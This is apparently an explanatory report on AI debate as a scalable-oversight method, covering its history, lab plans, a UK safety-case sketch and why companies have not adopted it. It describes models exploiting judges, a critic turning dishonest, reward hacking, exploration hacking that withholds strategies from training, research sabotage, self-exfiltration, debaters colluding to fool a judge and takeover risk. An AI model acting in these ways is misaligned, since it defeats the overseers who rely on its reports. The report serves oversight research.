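| Critic models such as CriticGPT | A separate model that points out flaws to the judge | An opposing debater | OpenAI announced plans in 2024 |
| Automated red-teaming | An opponent that tries to make the model fail | An argument for a judge to weigh | Yes |
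| A verifier whose objections another model checks | Objections that have to withstand scrutiny | A contest between the two sides | Yes |
| Several agents discussing an answer | An exchange of arguments | Training, and a weaker judge | Yes, as a product feature |

AI raters, the baseline in the DeepMind study, can be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave transcripts somewhat more favorable scores when testers said Claude had written them, a bias the company had last seen in Claude Opus 4.7. This bias would matter if a company used one Claude model to reward another.

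In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 self-critique method, a model criticizes its own answer according to a written principle and then rewrites it. The critic is not rewarded for finding the most damaging flaw, and it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. Debate between two copies of one model also has the problem of shared blind spots, but it does reward the debaters for finding the most damaging flaw.

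OpenAI's automated red-teaming, which it calls GPT-Red, comes closer to debate in one respect, because it trains a released model against an adversary. An automated attacker tries to make the model follow malicious instructions, such as those hidden in a document the model has to read, and the model trains to resist while still completing its legitimate task. On OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, Astra's success rate was 99.79 percent, up from 96.23, so about one eighteenth as many attacks got through. In a separate test of prompts meant to defeat the model's refusals, half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show that the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

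GPT-Red shows that a laboratory can train a commercial model against an opponent. But the opponent succeeds by making the model misbehave, not by persuading a judge that an answer is false. It is usually much easier to check whether a model obeyed a hidden instruction than whether its answer to a hard question is right, so the method doesn't need the help with judging hard questions that debate was invented to provide.

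Among released models, DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from November 2025, may have been trained in the way closest to debate. DeepSeek trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to find faults in them. A third model checked whether the faults were real. This resembles a debate in which the judge hears a reply to the critic. However, the verifier was rewarded for scoring proofs as human experts had scored them and for reporting genuine faults, so it gained nothing by condemning a correct proof. DeepSeek thus avoided the problem that Kenton and colleagues had with Bob, who stopped admitting that correct solutions were correct. But the method relied on expert scores, which supervisors lack on the questions debate is meant for.

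Multi-agent products look the most like debate to users. In 2025, for example, xAI released Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on a question in parallel and compare results. This is meant to improve the answer, and the discussion does not train the model.

Anthropic has also used a model to critique its own reporting. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model's review called the draft accurate but criticized it for describing one incident in detail and two related observations only in general terms. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe the other two. The exchange had a claim, an objection and an answer, and readers could judge between them. Anthropic presented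 it as an experimental check on a document, not as a training method.

### Debate in the laboratories' research plans

Laboratories have discussed plans for debate much more openly than they have reported using it. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described human-moderated debate between AI systems as the "main agenda" of his work with collaborators at New York University and Anthropic on getting truthful answers from language models. Dario Amodei, one of the method's three inventors, was by then running Anthropic.

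Bowman's plan set different requirements for the judge than the 2018 proposal did. Judges would practice on many questions and learn after each one whether they had been right. They would give a confident verdict only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for one answer. If one debater had clearly argued better but not settled the question, the judge should stay at 50–50. Debaters would back up factual claims with evidence the judge could inspect, such as a scientific paper or a program to run. Bowman was willing to leave many questions undecided as long as the confident verdicts were reliable.

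Bowman said an opponent was necessary because otherwise everything would depend on the judge noticing what was missing. He also required a high standard of proof, so that the judge couldn't simply side with whichever debater had performed better. An audience member asked why debaters should have to defend positions they didn't hold, when science makes progress through peer review, where authors argue for what they believe. Bowman replied that people can usually assume a colleague means what he says, but shouldn't assume this of a language model. He thought a criminal trial was a better comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

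Bowman acknowledged in the talk that judges in the New York University experiment with human debaters were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7 percent of the questions after months of practice. He also hoped to train judges on topics where someone could check the answers, then have them decide questions beyond ordinary human knowledge, but nobody knew whether the skill would carry over. He conceded that the approach would fail on questions where even the simplest correct argument was too complicated for any human judge. The original proposal had aimed to cover some of those questions.

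The plan drew on early experiments with Claude 2, which Anthropic described that fall. The debaters were research models, and Bowman reported that optimizing them raised their rating by about 100 Elo points, enough to beat an unoptimized version about 64 percent of the time. Nearly three years later, Anthropic's account of how it trained Fable 5.1 mentions the constitution, the crowd workers and the graders, but not the debates Bowman described. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic abandoned the plan or continued it privately.

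Laboratories widely use one product of debate research, though not for debate. GPQA, now a standard test of models' scientific knowledge, is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. David Rein and others at New York University wrote it because a long debate about a story could too easily reveal the whole story to the judge. They wanted questions that a capable outsider could not answer even after searching the web for half an hour or more, so that a judge would need the debaters. GPT-4 with access to search got 39 percent right.

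Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical approaches to the safety of advanced AI also included debate as one way for AI systems to help people judge work they could not evaluate alone. A published experiment, the 2026 training study, followed this plan. It also drew on the theoretical work, as its co-author Jonah Brown-Cohen had helped develop the protocols against obfuscated arguments.

### A government program and a new organization

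The most detailed account of how debate might support the release of a dangerous system came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their safety. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate to be honest and would keep training it after deployment. The argument depends on four claims:

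1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that does well at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Later experiments especially call the second claim into question. In the DeepMind runs, training made Alice more accurate but did not make Bob honest. A developer might avoid the problem by deploying only a model trained to play Alice, though that study used the same weights for both roles.

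The third claim also requires more of debate than the 2018 proposal did, because training has to continue for as long as the agent is in use. The fourth claim fits the theory well, because prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. That guarantee would be enough for an agent whose occasional mistakes do little damage, but not for one that could do great harm with a single action.

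Buhl and colleagues present this as a sketch and list the research problems to solve before it would be convincing. It shows how debate could fit into a decision to deploy a system, but no company has reported making one on this basis.

Konstantinos Voudouris, one of the institute's own researchers, also found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit judges' systematic biases, according to a summary of talks at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. Bob's overlong critiques in Kenton and colleagues' early runs are one example.

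Geoffrey Irving, a coauthor of the safety case, has worked on debate through much of his career. He helped invent it at OpenAI, later worked at Google DeepMind, and then became chief scientist of the UK institute. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast, it introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization, originally called Sequent, that works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Irving described its work as a "portfolio" of bets on the safety of superintelligence, so the organization isn't necessarily committed to debate.

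## Why debate has stayed out of production training

No laboratory has publicly explained why it doesn't train its released models with debate, but researchers who worked on the method have said why it wasn't ready or why they moved on. Explanations of the companies' choices are inferences from those statements and from the methods the companies do use.

### Models that could not argue

When Irving and his coauthors proposed debate, even RLHF, the simpler alternative, hardly worked on text. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that Christiano and another researcher, Alec Radford, had tried RLHF on language without success around the time he joined OpenAI in 2017. In March 2019 he told the Future of Life Institute that models could not yet hold general debates, but that very short ones might already be useful. In theory, a question, an answer and a single counterargument should do better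 than a question and an answer alone. He hoped to start with debates that short and work up.

That first step took seven years. In 2023, GPT-4 argued too poorly to replace human debaters. In October 2024, Julian Michael still said in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that "models aren't really that great at judging and debating." The main game in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues finally took the form Irving described, a solution followed by one critique.

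Weak models explain debate's absence from production training much better in the early years than in the later ones. By early 2024, models could argue about a story well enough to help human judges who could not read it, yet no company has since reported using debate to train a released model. If weak models had been the only obstacle, companies should have adopted debate soon after models could do this.

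Part of the obstacle remained in June 2026, when Irving said that models reasoning back and forth lose accuracy after a few steps, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. This would prevent the long recursive debates that the theory relies on, but a company could still add one critique to each answer, the version of debate that has worked so far.

### A guarantee with a gap in it

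Beth Barnes gave the clearest account of why a researcher stopped working on debate. In a 2021 interview with Filan, after she had stopped, she said obfuscated arguments made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping." Her team had dealt with evasion and ambiguity by changing the rules, but she thought this problem needed a completely different approach.

Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, one debater could claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data, and the other could challenge whichever claim was false. But an efficient model keeps the rule and discards the record of where it succeeded, so neither debater can tell which claim to challenge. Barnes hoped that imitative generalization, a technique based on Christiano's ideas, could make up for this limitation.

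The theoretical gap is thus a documented reason for a leading debate researcher to look elsewhere. It explains the companies' choices less well, because they adopted RLHF and AI raters, which never came with a guarantee either. Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments could defeat any scalable oversight method, including constitutional AI, once models do work that people can't reliably check. He also said that the labs do hardly any theory, because long experience has taught them that experiments work. If he is right, a flaw in a proof would hardly have influenced which training methods they chose.

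The lack of a guarantee may have indirectly kept debate out of production training. The main reason to accept such a complicated method was the hope that it would hold up against a capable and deceptive model. Without a guarantee, debate had to compete on measured results, and it had few of them for years.

### No demonstrated benefit until 2026

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues wrote that earlier experiments had found benefits only in toy settings, on tasks where the debaters had information the judge lacked, or in debates between models that received no further training. None had shown that debate training improved a highly capable model's own answers on problems it had not already mastered.

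Michael explained in *Empirical Progress on Debate* why such a result was hard to get. He expected debate to need many human judges and as much investment as companies had put into RLHF before it could compete. He called it "tricky to derisk," meaning that a company would have to spend a lot before learning whether it worked. He also pointed to the open technical problem of how to reward a choice between two wrong answers so that the model still improves. The proposer-critic games of 2026 partly avoid this problem because a critic can show that a solution is wrong without offering a better one.

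The test also needed problems that were hard enough for a strong model to learn from, but whose answers researchers could check afterwards. Wells and colleagues limited their model to 768 tokens of reasoning, a few hundred words. Kenton's group thinks they did so because the model had already nearly mastered the mathematics problems.

The lack of evidence that debate helped gave the laboratories a good reason to wait, but it can't fully explain why they did, because they were also best able to produce that evidence. They must also have had little need for debate or seen better uses for the money.

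The recent record is too short to test this explanation. Kenton's result was four months old in December 2026 and showed a small gain on one type of mathematics problem. Even a company that decided to use debate as soon as it read the paper might not have released the resulting model by then.

### The extra cost

Kenton and colleagues documented that debate needs more computation, more training steps and more complicated software than RLAIF. Irving had worried about efficiency before he invented debate, and he still did in 2026, when he told 80,000 Hours that the alignment methods that work may turn out to be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. He said developers might be able to use a method that was two to ten times slower during a temporary pause in AI development, but that this would be hard in "a pure mad race" between laboratories. He was talking about alignment methods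 in general and gave no estimate for debate.

Companies do adopt some expensive safeguards. Anthropic used an older model to monitor a production training run, and it stopped using many training environments that left room for cheating. In both cases, the company could see the benefit. Debate's benefits were less certain because the best available evidence was a small gain in mathematics and more stable training.

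Debate also has to compete with other uses of the same computing power, the simplest of which is a stronger judge. In Wells and colleagues' experiments, debate had no clear advantage when the judge was as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues gave debate and RLAIF the same weak judge, so their results don't show whether a company would gain more by using the extra computation for a stronger judge. But a laboratory training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as the judge.

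### Judges that debaters can fool

When Filan asked about persuasive but false arguments in 2021, Barnes said that many of the problems people think of first were relatively fixable, though she wasn't confident that everything would be fine. She suggested that monitors could watch for suspicious tactics, that the rules could ban certain kinds of rhetoric, and that developers could stop short of training for the most persuasive argument possible. Three years later, Michael proposed that judges accept arguments only from debaters who were clearly acting in good faith, and that the opponent help enforce this.

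By 2026 the concern had experimental support, because critics in two training studies had learned to exploit their judges. But judges can be exploited without debate too, and this hasn't stopped companies from using AI raters. In the DeepMind study, the judge was exploited sooner when it heard only from the solver, so a company worried about its judge would have had some reason to try debate.

Debate adds another way for training to fail. Under RLAIF, accuracy rose before it fell, so a developer who stopped early would still have had a better model. But in the first debate runs without word limits, the critic soon won almost every time, and some other early versions of debate did no better than RLAIF. An engineering team that tried a simple version of debate might have seen it do worse than the team's existing method and given up. This is speculation, since companies have published no such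 trials, but they would have little reason to publish a failed one.

### Simpler methods that worked well enough

Developers who already have the right answers don't need a judge, because they "would simply use them directly," as Kenton and colleagues put it. This is the case in much of the training in mathematics and coding.

Irving believes that companies have also been training models on harder-to-check tasks using AI critiques, in which a model judges the result, since OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't certain of this because he hadn't worked at a laboratory during that period. He thinks the approach works on somewhat fuzzy tasks but eventually breaks down. Meanwhile, companies can keep extending ordinary training to harder-to-check work by learning from how customers use their models and buying or generating data for the tasks they missed.

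Some researchers inside the companies have also been fairly satisfied with the results. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He had adapted the post from a document for Anthropic's staff. A company that shares this view can reasonably keep researching debate while training its current products by other means.

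This goes back to an old disagreement between Irving and Amodei, two of debate's inventors. Irving recalled that in 2018 or 2019, Amodei expected a model trained on many examples of good behavior to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving was less confident of this. He cited Sparrow, a DeepMind project from around 2022, whose model had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after the team taught it to write poetry.

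Much of the case for debate depends on whether good behavior reliably carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. If it does, accurate rewards on the checkable tasks may be enough; otherwise, developers need some way to reward good work on the rest.

The main evidence that the simpler methods are not good enough is that reward hacking persists. Irving said in June 2026 that laboratories had tried very hard to remove it and still found it in deployed models. Their methods were good enough to make useful products and let developers fix many faults as they appeared, but that is a lower standard than giving accurate rewards.

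Michael described a different limit in 2024. A model can be truthful and follow an instruction exactly, yet fail to do what the user wanted, because people often ask for something other than what they want. A judge who sees only the instruction can't detect this. Users also want different things, so no single debater could know which arguments matter to all of them. Much of companies' training aims at this kind of usefulness, so even a successful version of debate would have replaced only part of it.

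### Which obstacles lasted

| Obstacle | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models argue too poorly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in long debates |
| Gap in the theory | Known in principle | People produce obfuscated arguments | Solved if the whole argument is written out | Also solved for stable arguments |
| Debaters can fool the judge | Expected | Seen with human judges | Still seen, but less than in consultancy | Likely without restrictions |
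| No proven benefit from training a capable model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed for competition mathematics |
| Extra cost | Expected | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Confirmed |
| Simpler methods are good enough | Not yet for language | RLHF works for summaries | For most products | Mainly where someone can check the work |

Cost, exploitable judges and gaps in the theory were obstacles throughout. The last two can't have been decisive by themselves, because companies accepted both in the training methods they did adopt. The weakness of language models is enough to explain why nobody used debate in production before 2023.

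Debate's absence from production training between 2024 and 2026 is harder to explain, because models could argue by then. But nobody had shown that training them to debate improved their answers. Most plausibly, companies had cheaper methods and could fix the failures they saw in them, so they had little reason to fund a difficult experiment with an uncertain benefit. Low demand would then have limited the evidence for debate, and the lack of evidence would have kept demand low. Cost mattered because the expected benefit was small or unknown. It would matter less if debate solved an urgent problem for companies.

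### Work that few people can grade

If companies passed over debate because they could grade their models' work in other ways, demand for it should grow as grading gets harder. There are signs that this is happening. Kenton and colleagues list the long records of what coding agents have done among the things future judges will need help with. Aleksandr Bowkis of the UK AI Security Institute warned at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that even well-intentioned AI research agents can produce plausible but wrong results that neither people nor other agents easily detect. The problem is worse when agents tend to make the same mistakes.

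*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics. Debate becomes more useful if critics improve fast enough to keep up with the answers and the judge can still follow the criticism.

Christiano, who helped invent both RLHF and debate, now heads the Alignment Research Center. He had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave a podcast interview in November 2026, speaking as a private citizen. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

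His view supports the companies' choice in the short term. It also leaves room for debate, since a judge that hears from a trained critic is one kind of better grader, but companies can try stronger judges and better instructions first. That period may be very short, however, as Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow down.

A growing need for debate may not lead companies to adopt it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that developers notice when a training method produces a weak model, because they can't use it. He recalled that DeepMind once trained a version of AlphaGo that seemed superhuman when it played against itself and its predecessors, then lost badly to a person. The team changed the training and tried again. A model that has learned to hide its mistakes from its grader might never fail so obviously, and its developers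 would then see no reason to change their method.

The researchers most concerned about such failures are also not the ones training commercial models. Resolution, which Irving cofounded, has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving but plans no large training runs. It hopes to find out which methods work in theory and in smaller experiments, then persuade the laboratories to try them at scale.

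In mathematics, demand for debate may shrink instead. A program can now check every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long it is. In the 2018 paper, two debaters helped a judge find the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. If the proof were written formally, a proof-checking program would reject the faulty step without debaters or a judge. Irving calls proofs "a purely verifiable reward," and Resolution plans to take advantage of this by using AI to speed up its theoretical work.

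This makes debate less necessary in the field where debate training has its best result. But a proof checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In alignment theory, someone still has to decide whether those assumptions describe real AI systems. Irving expects the creative part of the work to be finding the right definitions, which a proof checker can't evaluate.

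## What the record shows about methods designed for the worst case

A company that relied on debate to restrain a capable and possibly deceptive model would need much stronger evidence than a small gain in mathematics. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched the safety case such a company might one day present and worked out what evidence it would require. They judged the argument "not strong with current techniques."

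### What a developer would have to show

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the model advises the staff and can't run code. Another copy, the agent that might sabotage the research, works for perhaps 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center.

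The four claims of the safety case need different kinds of support:

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | A proof that good debaters of realistic size exist, and signs that training has found them | Proofs for stable arguments; no established way to tell whether a model held back in training |
| Doing well at debate means being mostly honest | A proof for the debate rules, and judges without large shared biases | Proofs that assume accurate judges; better answers in mathematics, but a critic that stopped being honest |
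| The agent stays about as honest in use | Debate training that continues during deployment | No reported test |
| The setting tolerates some errors | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | An outline for one imagined setting |

The first claim can fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might know a strong counterargument and never use it. Rewards would then level off, as they do when training has finished. Buhl and colleagues listed six possible countermeasures but knew of no robust method. One countermeasure is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly drops, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. They considered exploration hacking the main danger at this step, but called that view "mostly a hunch."

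For the second claim, a developer can't just check the agent's answers, because people can't do this reliably. The sketch instead compares debate with a process, far too large to run, that would write out every argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that those answers are mostly true.

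Theorems help with the first half of that task, but the second half is harder. A researcher's sense of which project is promising may be correct but impossible to defend step by step. Debaters may also shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, as they did in OpenAI's physics debates. Cross-examination exposed those shifts, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include it.

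Biases that judges share are another danger. They could also weaken the final check, in which the company uses a paper only if it passes several separate debates. Suppose that one debate wrongly approves a false paper 20 percent of the time. Ten debates would all approve it about once in 10 million cases if their mistakes were independent, but nearly 20 percent of the time if every mistake came from the same bias.

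### The low-stakes assumption

The safety case works only in a low-stakes setting, a term that Buhl and colleagues take from Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if

(the most that one decision can cost) × (the number of decisions before the next retraining)

is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a bad decision can waste at most one day of research and the company retrains the agent after every 20 decisions, it risks 20 days of work. A large company could accept that. But if a single decision could let the agent copy itself out of the data center, retraining afterwards would come too late.

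The sketch therefore treats every error as the most harmful action available, as if the agent were looking for chances to do damage, and relies on the setting to limit the harm. It also assumes the agent is not *extremely* superhuman and so can't manipulate its own training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the most dangerous systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings, where the last two claims hold. In higher-stakes settings, they hope a company could debate possible actions before the agent takes them, or find out in advance which situations make it behave badly, but they are far from confident in either idea.

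Google DeepMind's 2026 training result falls far short of this standard. The solver trained by debate still got about a quarter of new problems wrong, and the sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. If an agent with that error rate took 1,000 actions in one run, the company would have to show that about 250 of the worst available actions could not sabotage a paper. The comparison is harsh because competition problems may be harder than most steps in research. Many mistakes also come from lack of skill, but the sketch makes no allowance for them. The DeepMind study also measured reward hacking, an ordinary training problem, and a higher average score does not limit what a deceptive model could do on the questions where its judge is weakest.

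Buhl and colleagues named five areas for research: better debate rules, experiments, exploration hacking, high-stakes settings, and whether a model that answers honestly will also act well. Published work on debate since then has mostly concerned the first two. In an online summary, they said debate can give accurate rewards only when combined with exploration guarantees, good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. Even fully successful debate rules would therefore supply only part of the safety case.

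### Why start from the worst case

Christiano explained in *My research methodology* why he accepts such a demanding standard. Most ways to prevent serious misalignment depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how this changes as they grow. If a method works regardless of those facts, researchers can develop it without waiting to learn them. He also expects to make faster progress this way, because it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how it behaves in practice.

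Christiano's work alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. In one example, a system plans its actions by predicting what its cameras will show and choosing the future that people rate highest. If the system understands the world better than the raters do, it could find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows the raters pleasant but false images. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, but it was plausible, and that was enough for him to conclude that human feedback fails in the worst case.

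He told a similar story about a family of methods that includes debate. In it, a model learns to predict videos and can also predict things that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. As with the rule of thumb in Barnes's example, the debaters can't retrace how training arrived at these predictions. A company must either give up the predictions and fall behind its competitors, or trust them even though no debater can justify them. So although he had helped invent debate, he believed that it failed his test, at least in its existing form.

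Christiano thought failures would be valuable too, because if no algorithm passed, the search might identify simple "hard cases" that explain why alignment is difficult. But he did not expect theory to be enough. He saw perhaps a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experiments would matter, and he wanted both kinds of work to proceed in parallel.

### Elegant methods without users

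Debate's history can support the harsh verdict that researchers who design for the worst case produce elegant guarantees for methods developers won't use, while the useful part of their work is an ordinary idea about criticism. Theorists kept refining their protocols, but the game that improved training in 2026 consisted of a solution and a short critique, with no recursion. An engineer could have invented it without knowing any complexity theory.

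RLHF seems to strengthen this argument. Some of the same researchers helped develop it, companies adopted it widely, and it fails Christiano's worst-case test, as his story about the cameras shows. But RLHF was simpler and cheaper than debate, which could explain why companies chose it. Its success also shows that researchers interested in the worst case can produce practical methods.

Worst-case research, as Christiano defines it, also takes practical needs into account. He rejects an algorithm if he can tell a plausible story in which it is uncompetitive, so a safe method would fail his test if it were too expensive to use. He also expected a really good algorithm to require orders of magnitude more applied work than theoretical work. No company has reported investing in debate on that scale, so debate's history can't show how a worst-case method performs after a company has funded the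 engineering.

The harsh verdict is most convincing about the order in which the work was done. Irving and his coauthors proposed experiments from the beginning, but a decisive training test had to wait for better models, while theory could advance without one. This left researchers with detailed protocols and little idea of which parts would matter in training. Still, a narrower goal might not have brought debate into production sooner.

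### A method for systems still to come

A more sympathetic explanation is that companies have not needed debate yet. In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, asked whether developers had encountered the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, and answered "no, not really!" He said people could still read a record of a model's actions and understand what was wrong with them, though help from other models was useful when the record was long. If he was right, the absence of debate from production is no evidence that it would fail when companies need it.

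Anthropic's later experience with reward hacking partly fits this account, since guessing a password at a login screen is easy to recognize as cheating once someone looks. But the DeepMind experiment shows that debate can also help when a weaker model is the judge, long before the model in training surpasses people. Debate might therefore have been useful earlier than Hubinger's argument implies.

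Supporters can also say "not yet" forever to excuse an unused method. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance when companies will need debate, perhaps when skilled reviewers with plenty of time can no longer tell a model's good work from its bad work. That point could be close. In November 2026, Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI systems taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

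The DeepMind researchers warned that misaligned debaters might cooperate to fool the judge, so a company that waited until people could no longer supervise its models might start too late for debate to work well. Hubinger also wanted researchers to work on the hard problems early, partly because a race between companies might leave no time later. He thought that models were becoming capable enough to get scalable oversight methods "off the ground." His argument better justifies leaving debate out of past products than postponing the research.

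### What other researchers gained

Debate may also have been worthwhile for its contributions to other work. In his 2023 talk, Bowman called Anthropic's debate plan a "fork" of older ideas, especially the 2018 paper, and said his team owed them "a big debt." The safety case sketch became the basis for the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. Research on debate also produced the GPQA test and led to the discovery of obfuscated arguments.

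Some of these benefits are less impressive than they look. Debate's influence on Bowman mainly shows that research on debate led to more research on debate, and one of debate's inventors helped write the UK institute's agenda. People far outside the field use GPQA, but other researchers could have seen the value of difficult questions that a web search can't answer. Any able group that worked on a problem for eight years would probably produce something useful along the way. Crediting debate with a special advantage would require knowing what the same people would have achieved on another project.

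The discovery of obfuscated arguments is the strongest example, because it depended on the high standard Barnes and her colleagues had set. A team measuring average accuracy could have counted the same debates as a few more wrong verdicts. Christiano had hoped for this kind of result when he wrote about hard cases. Researchers can use such a finding even if no company ever trains a model by debate.

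### How hard a search the judge can withstand

The most serious objection is that debate would fail in the true worst case anyway. In *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Richard Ngo based part of his argument on a theory by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier. They hold that people evolved explicit reasoning more to justify themselves, persuade others and evaluate others' arguments than to find the truth on their own. If so, a contest between arguments may suit human judges well.

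Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, raised two objections in the discussion below the post. He first argued that when one person evolves the ability to appreciate a new kind of argument, it doesn't help that person persuade others, because they can't appreciate it yet. The ability to recognize good arguments must therefore have been useful for something other than winning arguments. Ngo replied that he had not meant that reasoning was arbitrary. He thought it had developed through a contest between speakers trying to persuade and listeners trying to tell more correct arguments from less correct ones.

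Yudkowsky's second objection is more important for debate. He imagined an AI system that writes sentences and a person who rates each one. Let V be a sentence's true value, D the error in the rating, and U = V + D the rating itself. If V and D are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the sentences with rating u have an average true value of

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D))

where Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If both variances are 1, a sentence rated 3 has an average true value of 1.5. If the error's variance is 10, a sentence rated 11 has an average true value of only 1. Highly rated sentences are still better than average in this simple model, but much worse than they look.

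Real ratings can be worse, because people judge some kinds of sentences much less reliably than others. A system that searches for the highest ratings will tend to find the areas where raters make their biggest mistakes. Yudkowsky compared this to early search engines that ranked pages by how often they contained a word such as "omelet," which worked until spammers filled their pages with the word. He argued that people can tell good arguments from bad ones under pressure from other people, but that a strong enough search would break that ability in ways nobody could predict.

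Ngo agreed, and gave this as one reason debate could be valuable. He hoped it would let people evaluate more complex arguments reliably. In the formula, an opponent who exposes mistakes would reduce the rating errors. If their variance fell from 10 to 1, a sentence rated 11 would have an average true value of 5.5 instead of 1. The opponent would not help where it can't make the judge understand the mistake. Ngo expected debate to fail eventually, but hoped people could first use it to find a more scalable solution to alignment. He had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

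Another commenter suggested showing the judge only one step of an argument at a time. A person who checks isolated steps of a mathematical proof is much harder to manipulate, and a proof can answer a more complex question without more complex steps. OpenAI's recursive debates followed the same idea. But nobody knew whether ordinary arguments could be divided this way, and one reason to doubt it is that words may change meaning between steps.

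In the DeepMind training runs, the solver learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, as expected from Yudkowsky's argument. Adding a critic largely prevented this, which fits Ngo's hope. But the solver was not superhuman, so the experiment can't show how well debate would work against a far stronger search.

Yudkowsky debated Irving in person for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and held a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

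Irving disagreed, but not because he was confident in current methods. In June 2026 he had told 80,000 Hours that he expected a "phase shift" as models passed human ability, and that all the present evidence came from before it. Nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work reliably for a model with superintelligent rules of thumb. In his own version of Yudkowsky's argument, a Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving had noticed the same effect in his own game, which got worse when he played too many weak opponents.

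Irving was more hopeful about training that starts close enough to good behavior. A model that helps supervise itself might then move closer to that behavior as it improves. But with the wrong algorithm, there may be no stable good outcome, and more training would make things worse. This hope depends less on how strong the judge is at any one moment than on whether the whole training process corrects its own mistakes.

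Debate's supporters concede much of the objection. Ngo expected debate to break at some point, and Buhl and colleagues confined their safety case to low-stakes settings. These limits are a good reason not to rely on debate alone for a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to reject it altogether. Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems under careful conditions could do essential alignment research before more dangerous systems arrive. The plan Christiano discussed with Patel also depends on AI systems finding a solution while they are rapidly improving. A method that works for only a limited time could help with either plan if its users can tell when to stop trusting it, but the training experiments have not established how they could tell.

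### What a comparison would need

Debate is only one proposal, so its lack of production use is weak evidence that designing for the worst case hinders adoption. Suppose that 30 percent of safety proposals reach production within eight years, whether or not they were designed for the worst case. Any one worst-case proposal would then have a 70 percent chance of going unused, so a single failure would be unsurprising. Ten independent proposals would all go unused only about 3 percent of the time, so a record of ten failures would be informative.

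Researchers would need a list of proposals from the same period to make this comparison, compiled without regard to what became of them. The list could include amplification, recursive reward modeling (which uses AI assistants to help people evaluate results), imitative generalization, RLHF and constitutional AI. The researchers would classify each proposal by the aim stated in its original paper, because inventors may describe their aims differently after a success or failure. They would also have to compare proposals that require similar resources, and account for when models became capable of using them and whether a method requiring fewer resources did the same job.

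The sample would still be small, and the methods in it would not be independent, because Christiano helped develop several of them and a handful of companies made most of the decisions about using them. Undisclosed training methods would make the counts less reliable. A company is also more likely to announce a method that improves its products than one that protects against a failure nobody has seen, so the public record could make worst-case methods look less widely used than they are.

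Adoption is also the wrong measure for some of these questions. To find out whether debate was simply early, researchers would have to record when people lost the ability to check a model's work and see which methods companies used after that. To measure indirect benefits, they would have to trace where each project's ideas and data sets went, and compare projects that cost about the same. To find out whether debate can withstand a model trying to defeat it, they would need determined attempts to break trained debaters and proofs that make realistic assumptions about judges.
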